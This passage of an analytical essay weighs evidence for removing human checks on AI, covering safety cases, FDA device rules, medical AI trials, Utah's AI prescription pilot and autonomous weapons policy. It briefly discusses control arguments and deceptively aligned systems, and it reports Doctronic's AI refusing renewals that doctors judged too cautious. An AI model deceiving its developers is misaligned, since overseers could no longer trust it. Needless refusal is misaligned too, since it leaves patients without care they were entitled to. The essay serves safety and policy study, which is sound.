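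Hawkins would have authors look for significant defeaters each time they add a layer to the argument, while they can still change the design, instead of leaving the challenge to reviewers at the end. The authors also record the challenges they have answered. In the pump example, someone worries that users might modify the pump, the developers answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof, and a later reader can look up the exchange.

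This should help, though authors may still choose challenges they know they can answer. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias. The hospital could partly avoid this problem by giving the senior nurse, who is biased in the opposite direction, access to the test data and paying her or him to write the challenges.

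A safety case also needs upkeep, because its assumptions can stop being true. If the triage tool gets an update, or a shift has only one nurse with recent practice, the argument in the table no longer covers the hospital's practice. The board could assign someone to monitor each assumption and decide in advance that the nurse returns when one fails. Otherwise the department may file the case away and rely on it for years.

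### Safety cases for advanced AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The developer would have to show that the probability of this during a fixed period is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Their framework has six steps:

- define the AI systems, the supporting software and people, and the setting;
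- turn "catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes;
- justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the system;
- divide the whole into smaller subsystems;
- show that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself;
- show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

Clymer and colleagues group the possible arguments by why the system would not cause a catastrophe. An inability argument is that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring prevent the system from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments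 in this order as AI became more powerful.

The categories are also useful for ordinary human checks. A triage tool can harm a patient, so the hospital has no inability argument. While a nurse confirms each output, the hospital has a control argument, because the nurse can catch the tool's errors. Removing the nurse removes much of that argument, and the hospital then has to rely mainly on the tool's trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues point out that trustworthiness is hard to show when the conditions of use differ from the tests, or when rare inputs cause bad failures. If the department head removes the nurse, the rest of the safety case has to be revised too.

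Buhl and colleagues focus on how companies and governments would use safety cases. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. They think fixed rules would quickly become outdated because the field moves so fast, and that developers should carry the burden of proof because they have more information and expertise than regulators. One objective they suggest as an example is that a system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths should be below one in ten million.

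No developer could measure a probability that small by counting accidents, so the safety case depends almost entirely on its argument. Buhl and colleagues thought inability arguments were feasible in 2024, but that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust. In their view, developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until someone can write an adequate case for it, so the developer has to wait if the science is not good enough to support one.

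A supporter of default autonomy could object that requiring a safety case might keep a safe and useful system out of use for years. Buhl and colleagues reply that it is hard to imagine a system that people could reasonably be confident in without being able to write down why. That seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a system can be safe before anyone has good reason to be confident in it, and the burden of proof would then delay its use.

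### Justifying a finished system

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI leave out much of the engineering method they are named after. In older industries, engineers start the safety case before they build anything and use it to guide the design. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished system is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests are only part of the argument that an engine is safe, whereas an AI developer may argue that its system is safe mainly because testers found nothing wrong, which comes close to treating a failure to find faults as proof of safety.

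The objection applies better to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the case during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge Buhl and colleagues' discussion but consider it too brief. They also reject a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers should read a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They write that engineers originally meant risk cases to *replace* safety cases, and that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history doesn't seem a strong reason against trying the two together, particularly when whoever writes a safety case has so much to gain from approval.

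Their example of an alternative safety case starts from the claim that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two dangers: that the system helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it is deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the case needs evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment.

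For weapons, the developer first considers whether it can remove the danger altogether, which is probably impossible because the training data are so large that some dangerous information will remain. It can then train the system on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and add further safeguards because this training is imperfect. Somebody in the company must decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. That person must also consider any new risk the remedy creates, since training on human feedback can make a system more likely to flatter its users.

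This is a better guide for a developer than a list of tests to run at the end. But the example takes its evidence from research on various systems, so it illustrates the form of a safety case without showing that any particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues also note that the severity of an existential catastrophe might seem infinite, and suggest ALARP to keep the assessment workable. But if the severity were infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop reducing it under ALARP. Someone still has to put a limit on the severity of the harm or decide what level of risk is low enough.

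A hospital that buys a finished triage tool cannot guide its development, but it can start its own safety case before it signs the contract. It would then consider who will enter the patients' symptoms while it could still ask for a different screen or choose a different tool. It could also require notice of every update as a condition of the purchase. A department head who starts the safety case only when the nurses are about to leave has much less bargaining power.

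## Medical device rules and the evidence that replaces supervision

In the United States, a department head may buy a triage tool whose developer never had to prove to a regulator that it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but some software does not count as a device if a clinician, such as a nurse, can check the reasoning behind its advice. If the software acts alone, the developer usually has to justify it to the FDA before selling it.

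### Software that a clinician can check

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of it. Two guides by law firms, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the four criteria. To be exempt, software must:

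- not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline;
- support a health professional's decisions or recommend what to do;
- be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, software that reads X-rays is a device even if a radiologist checks every image. Software that advises patients directly is generally a device too, according to the CITI Program, a training provider. But if a tool works from records and symptoms, human review can exempt it from the device rules.

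The hospital's triage tool is roughly of that kind. If it shows the nurse why it chose each level of urgency, its developer can at least argue that it meets all four criteria. If the developer sold a version that placed patients in the queue by itself, no professional would review its decisions, and the developer could no longer make that argument.

The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer can meet it by displaying the reasons on the screen, and nobody has to measure whether nurses read them. A nurse with ten seconds per patient may protect patients hardly better than no nurse, yet the FDA might require a clinical trial for the autonomous version and nothing for the supervised one. This gives developers a reason to keep a nominal reviewer in the process. The FDA also looks mainly at how the developer intends people to use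 a product, so the tool's legal status might not change if a hospital later stopped giving nurses time to read the reasons.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias and treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer or supported time-critical decisions, which would have covered most triage. Covington reports that critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, thought the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute and was holding back useful software. They had a point about simple tools. A program that looks up a dosing guideline is easy to check, and a full FDA review would probably cost more than it was worth.

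On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance. According to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, broadly when only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA commissioner Makary said that the guidance and a companion document on wellness products would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA unusually issued both without asking for public comment.

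Letting software show a single option is sensible when there is only one good answer, since adding bad options would help nobody. But the developer's software determines whether there is only one. A clinician shown one option can simply agree instead of comparing alternatives, and people who check machines already agree too readily. The new policy therefore relies more on the clinician in the cases where the software gives the clinician the least to think about.

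### Three routes to market

Some low-risk devices need no advance review. For the rest, the FDA has three main routes.

| Route | Typical product | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar product already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to that product: it has the same intended use, and any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it as safe and effective |
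| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar product | General rules, plus any special requirements for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |

All three FDA pathways put the burden of proof on the developer, but what has to be proved differs. The developer must show that the device is safe and effective for De Novo and premarket approval, but for a 510(k) mostly has to show that it resembles an earlier one. Well over 90% of the AI devices on the FDA's public list came to market through a 510(k).

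Resemblance can be good evidence. If a triage tool had passed a large trial and a competitor's tool gave the same answers on the same patients, a second trial would add little. But the older product may never have passed a trial. When the present system began in 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market, and later products could claim equivalence to them. The US Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety", and that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, against 1,200 on a premarket approval. Those figures are old, and the FDA now asks for more, but the legal test is still equivalence. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route, but the FDA declined.

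The FDA cleared DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier devices. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. In 2013 the researchers Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced those earlier devices back more than five decades and found 95 of them, each resembling the ones before it.

AI software adds another difficulty, because two programs can have the same purpose but work in different ways. In 2023, Muehlematter and colleagues mapped the predecessors of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third were based directly on products that did not use AI. That does not make them unsafe, and the FDA can ask for performance data in a 510(k), as it often does for AI. But showing that new software marks the same spots on a scan as older software does not prove that either one helps patients, so hospitals should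 not treat FDA clearance as proof of that benefit.

The developer of an autonomous triage tool probably could not use this route by pointing to a tool that advises nurses. Acting alone is arguably a different intended use, so the developer would need either a De Novo request or another autonomous tool to compare with.

### Approving updates in advance

Evidence gathered on one version of a device's software may not apply after an update. The FDA ordinarily requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages bad updates, but also good ones, including repairs to faults that patients are already exposed to.

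In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes to a medical device before the developer makes them, through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the developer describes the changes, sets out how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For AI, the testing part covers where new data will come from, how the developer will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will learn about the update. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release any update that follows it without asking again.

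For example, the triage tool's developer might plan to retrain it every six months on recent patients. The plan could require each new version to match the old one on a fixed set of 50,000 past cases and to miss no more of 2,000 confirmed heart attacks than the old one did. A version that failed would not be released. The developer would still bear the burden of proof, meeting it once for the method and again for each version through its own tests.

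This arrangement is only as good as the tests. Nobody outside the company has to look at the results before an update goes out, and a developer that reuses the same 2,000 heart attacks for years may end up with a tool that does very well on those cases but worse on others. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so a developer would probably need a separate submission to turn an advisory tool into one that acts alone.

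### IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. There was no similar product, so the developer, IDx, used the De Novo route.

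The trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received a few hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without regard to the software's result.

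Results were available for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). IDx had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. With only 198 diseased patients, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%, so the trial did not establish that it is above 85%. About 4% of patients whose eyes could be graded got no result from the software because its images were too poor.

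This trial avoided the evidence trap because no doctor corrected the software's answers and every participant got the detailed examination, whatever the software found. The researchers could therefore count the 25 patients it missed. The trial could also be small because the disease was far more common than a triage tool's severe errors.

The researchers did not have ordinary doctors examine the same patients, so the trial could not show whether the software was better or worse than the person it might replace. They also did not follow patients to find out whether screening saved anyone's sight. The missing comparison with doctors matters less than it might seem, because many people with diabetes never get the recommended yearly eye exam, and for them the alternative to the software was often no test. The system also removed human judgment from only one step. A specialist still examines everyone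 it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, while a missed case may go unnoticed for a year.

The FDA could then clear other products as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, and in 2020 it cleared a rival, EyeArt, this way. But the FDA had attached special requirements to the new category, including clinical data on how often the software is right, so EyeArt's developer had to run its own trial. The 510(k) route can therefore require real evidence, if the FDA sets a high enough standard for the first product of its kind.

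### Replacing the second reader in Sweden

MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme, is probably the best trial of reduced human checking in medicine. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, a commercial AI system scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Two radiologists read the other women's mammograms without AI.

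*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority.

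The "12%" in the headlines comes from the ratio of those two rates. The underlying counts are about 82 women against 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be luck. A rough calculation puts the plausible range between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. So the trial supports the claim that screening with one reader and AI misses about as few cancers as screening with two readers, but not that it misses fewer.

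Other results favoured the AI group more clearly. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. As with any screening that finds more cancers, some of the extra ones might never have caused harm, and detecting those would raise the 80.5% figure without helping anyone. The AI group also had 21% fewer large interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types, which is somewhat reassuring, though these percentages are based on small numbers.

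MASAI's design avoids most of the possible objections to evidence for removing a check. The trial ran the new arrangement instead of estimating its effects from records, and compared it with the one it would replace. It also measured an outcome that becomes apparent on its own, because a missed tumour eventually causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening.

Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared at the end of January 2026. By then, a developer could have replaced the software several times. At least one radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial provides no evidence about how the AI would perform if a hospital dropped the last radiologist.

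### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying something bolder with much less evidence. The company Doctronic has built an AI system that renews prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

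The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances. The agreed list of 192 drugs includes many mild ones, such as vitamin D, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

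Human review shrinks in three phases:

- for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy;
- for the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards;
- after that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls these safeguards meaningful. They are the right kind of safeguard, but they cover few cases. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a dangerous error would show only that the error rate is probably below about one in 80. A system that made a dangerous error once in 200 patients would have a 29% chance of getting through the first phase without one. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each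 class of drugs. That would be a good deal better, but the signed agreement sets the number by patients, not by renewals in each class.

In the last phase, doctors would be slow to catch rare errors. Suppose the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them were dangerous. Doctors who reviewed a random 5% would miss all ten in about 60% of months.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no threshold that these figures must meet before the pilot moves to the next phase. The state can cancel at any time and for any reason, but it has no standard of proof. The company therefore cannot know what record would be good enough, and critics cannot use any result to show that it has failed.

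Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. From the second phase on, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not looked at the case when the patient got the medicine. Injured patients can still sue.

#### Results and critics

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI declined to renew in 28% of all cases, and doctors thought it was too cautious in about a third of those.

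The 97% agreement rate is a generous measure. A second opinion was available only when the first doctor hesitated, so it could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they would probably miss the problem too and record that they agreed. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review, which should help, particularly if some of those reviewers question patients themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

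Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of the overcautious cases. This might well help patients, but the doctors' checks would have covered the system as it was before the tuning.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so these results all come from a period when a doctor could stop any renewal.

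The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only once it was live. In April it urged the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review when it is made. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused to suspend the pilot, on the grounds that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was mostly about what happens once doctors stop reviewing every decision.

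But the critics assume a human check that may not exist in that form. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more careful than they are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison when it considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, weighing that requirement against the information clinicians usually have when they renew. As designed, the pilot measures whether doctors agree with the AI, which cannot show who is right. It could settle some of this by sending a random half of patients to ordinary doctors and comparing the two groups after a year.

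Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's, and software that deals directly with patients is generally a medical device under federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. So the federal burden of proof may well apply to Doctronic without anyone enforcing it.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a further step in Utah, a one-year pilot in which the company Nolla Health's AI issues *first* prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews them daily after they are issued for the next 500, and doctors then review a weekly sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. The law professor Sara Gerke asked whether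 the product needed FDA review before the pilot started, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. On the evidence alone, this pilot is easier to defend than Doctronic's, although 100 patients is a thin basis for autonomy in either case. A first prescription takes more judgment than a renewal, but the system can choose only from approved treatments, and the wrong acne cream does far less damage than the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

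### The UK's National Commission

Britain may soon change these duties. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an expert body set up by the country's device regulator, the MHRA, published its recommendations on 10 September. The government has promised to respond but has not yet committed to any of them. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, thought the current rules insufficient, though these were people interested enough to respond.

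According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), the Commission wants new tools introduced in stages and monitored continuously, and suggests stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants faster access to effective tools, and found that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare only with human oversight, strong safety standards and openness about its use.

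Compared with the American rules, the British plan would move much of the burden of production from before a product's release to afterwards. That seems right for software that changes every few months. It would have caught the problem that MASAI's final results describe a version of the software from years earlier, and it would spare patients the wait for perfect evidence that critics of slow drug approval have long complained about. But monitoring can replace advance proof only if a bad result has consequences. Utah also has staged rollout and monthly reports, but without pass marks, nobody has to act on the results. The stronger enforcement powers in the British plan therefore deserve the most attention.

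The Commission also wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a product, from design through to testing. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, reports that England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, very much welcomed this. The weak point in the American exemption is that, under the Cures Act, a developer need only intend for nurses to be able to read the reasons on the screen. A developer who had to test its tool with real, hurried nurses would find out whether they read them.

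HSSIB also praised the Commission's emphasis on sharing responsibility among developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians. Each holds part of the evidence. The developer knows how it trained the tool, and only the hospital knows how many patients each nurse sees. A burden of persuasion is harder to share, because one party has to lose when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer tested its tool only with a nurse present and the hospital assumed it also worked without one, both could say they had done their part, and patients would bear the risk.

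## Autonomous weapons and whether any evidence could be enough

A department head who wants to drop the triage nurse can usually find out what evidence would satisfy the nurse's defenders. This is harder with autonomous weapons, because some defenders of human control would change their minds if the evidence were good enough, others would not, and the two groups often campaign together.

The U.S. military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Examples include a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself and a drone that searches a valley for people carrying rifles. The law of war governs the use of both. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the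 expected military advantage.

On one view, human control is a rebuttable presumption. Soldiers should decide whom to kill until someone shows that a weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as they do. On the other view, no performance record could justify leaving that decision to a machine. One way to tell which view someone holds is to ask whether it would matter if a weapon mistakenly killed half as many civilians as soldiers would. If they say no, more test results won't persuade them.

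### The argument from dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made a similar case in a 2013 report. The argument has roughly four steps:

- Killing a person is permissible only if someone who understands what a human life is worth has weighed the reasons for it.
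- A machine does not understand this.
- When a weapon picks its own target, no human has weighed the reasons for that death either.
- So the weapon's use wrongs the person it kills, even if that person was a lawful target.

The first premise may rule out too much. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals in it, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. Defenders of the premise can reply that the gunner at least knows there are soldiers there and decides to kill them. That difference is real, but it involves much less respect for the soldiers than the word "dignity" suggests.

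The second premise is difficult to test. AI systems can now write careful arguments about whether an attack is justified. Someone who thinks moral understanding means reliably giving good reasons and acting on them might say that a machine could have it. Heyns objected that machines have neither morality nor mortality. If understanding the value of a life requires being mortal, no amount of good behaviour would show that a machine has that understanding.

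Whether the third premise is true depends on how people use the weapon. An officer who sends it to destroy tanks in an empty stretch of desert for one hour has weighed most of the relevant considerations, unlike one who releases it over a city for a week to look for fighters. The argument therefore counts more against weapons that move over wide areas and target people than against autonomy in general.

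Even if all three premises hold, the wrong has to be weighed against the lives a better weapon might save. Suppose soldiers taking a town would kill 100 enemy fighters and, by mistake, 20 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill the same 100 fighters and only 5 civilians. The weapons would save 15 lives, but 105 people would die by a machine's decision. If each such death involves an extra wrong worth more than one seventh of a life, the soldiers are the better choice. A flawless weapon would save all 20 civilians but still kill the 100 fighters, so anyone who weighed each wrong at more than one fifth of a life would reject it too. Someone can therefore treat dignity as one consideration among others and still conclude that no accuracy record would be enough, at least in battles like this one. But the fighters and civilians whose dignity is at stake might well consider the wrong much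 smaller, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

### The argument from responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for that responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could behave unpredictably. The commander could not predict or control which target it chose. The machine can't be punished in any sense that matters. Since none of them can fairly be blamed, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

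The premise about just war seems too strict. Soldiers already kill civilians in honest mistakes for which no individual deserves punishment, and the state usually responds by investigating and paying compensation. It could do the same for a weapon's mistakes.

The claim about the commander is also doubtful. Someone who releases a dangerous dog into a playground is responsible for what it does because nobody could predict it. A commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians has also taken a risk and can be held responsible for it. It is harder to blame a commander who had good test results and used the weapon as instructed. A government could make that commander legally liable, but this might only create another "moral crumple zone", with the commander taking the blame for the designers and buyers.

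Unlike the dignity argument, this one can be answered with evidence. A government would have to name the people who answer for the weapon and show that they understood its limits and had the power to refuse it. Evidence about the weapon's accuracy would not address the argument.

### The case against a ban

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that engineers could build autonomous weapons that follow the law of war more reliably than people do, at least in narrow situations such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin attributes much of this misconduct to fear, anger, revenge and self-preservation. He argues that a robot has none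 of these, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. If he is right, banning such weapons would lead to more civilian deaths.

But emotions also restrain people. Soldiers have spared enemies out of pity and have refused to fire on crowds. A robot without anger would also lack mercy, and would carry out a massacre if a commander with the codes ordered one. Arkin's premise about engineering is more plausible for distinction than for proportionality. A camera can recognise a tank, but civilians lose protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so whether a man carrying a shovel at night is a lawful target may depend on why he is carrying it. Proportionality is harder because there is no formula for how many civilian deaths would be "excessive" for the capture of a bridge.

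The survey also describes soldiers without technical aids. Much of what Arkin wants from a robot, such as better sensors and a warning when an attack looks unlawful, could also be given to a soldier. So the weapon would have to do at least as well as a soldier with those aids before removing the soldier could be justified.

Arkin has supported a moratorium until weapons reach this standard, rather than a ban. That leaves the burden of proof with the people who want to use them. Arkin therefore defends human oversight as the default, though he expects that default to change.

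The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argue that weapons become autonomous gradually, through features such as automatic steering and target tracking, so it would be hard to define in a treaty which weapons are banned. They add that a ban would be hard to verify, since a software update might make a supervised weapon autonomous, and that it would mostly bind states that already obey the law. Because these weapons might also reduce civilian harm, Anderson and Waxman prefer to build on the existing law of war, with legal reviews of each weapon and shared standards that develop with the technology.

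The gradual increase in weapons' autonomy is by itself a weak objection to a ban, because laws often draw lines across gradual differences, as speed limits do. The difficulty of verifying compliance is a stronger objection. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held, but armies had less use for those lasers than they have for autonomous drones. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty once they felt threatened by Russia, despite the treaty's considerable moral authority. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come under similar pressure.

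Anderson and Waxman regard dignity as a principle that people either accept or don't, and think what matters is how consistently a weapon behaves. Their alternative to a ban depends on whether governments review their weapons strictly, and the United States has the best-known rules for doing so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. A person does not have to approve each shot, and an officer might exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to launch the weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision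 that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised both versions for leaving "appropriate" undefined.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use.

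| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design makes room for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, the training and the tactics allow it |
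| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Limits | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, and someone monitors changes in how and where they use the weapon |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

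If nobody submits the evidence, the military may not field the weapon. Oversight is therefore the default, and the branch that wants the weapon bears the burden of proof. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. This rule is stricter than the FDA's for medical devices, which allows advance approval of updates.

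The standard of proof is much vaguer. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and how much is sufficient depends on the consequences of an unintended attack. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. This is sensible, and close to weighing the harm of a mistake against the benefit. But the directive sets no numerical thresholds. It assigns an official to oversee research towards minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so reviewers could in principle approve a weapon before anyone has set them.

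The exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and some non-lethal weapons. They also cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Exempting missile defence makes sense, since people react too slowly for it and a missile is easier to recognise than a fighter. The waiver is harder to justify, because it lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and most needs in a war are urgent.

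It is also unclear how often anyone has had to meet this burden. In 2023 Breaking Defense discussed a Pentagon statement implying that either no weapon had met the conditions for senior review or any that did had received a waiver. It noted that more recent statements were ambiguous. If no weapon has been through the review, we know little about how strictly officials would apply it.

### The 2026 rewrite

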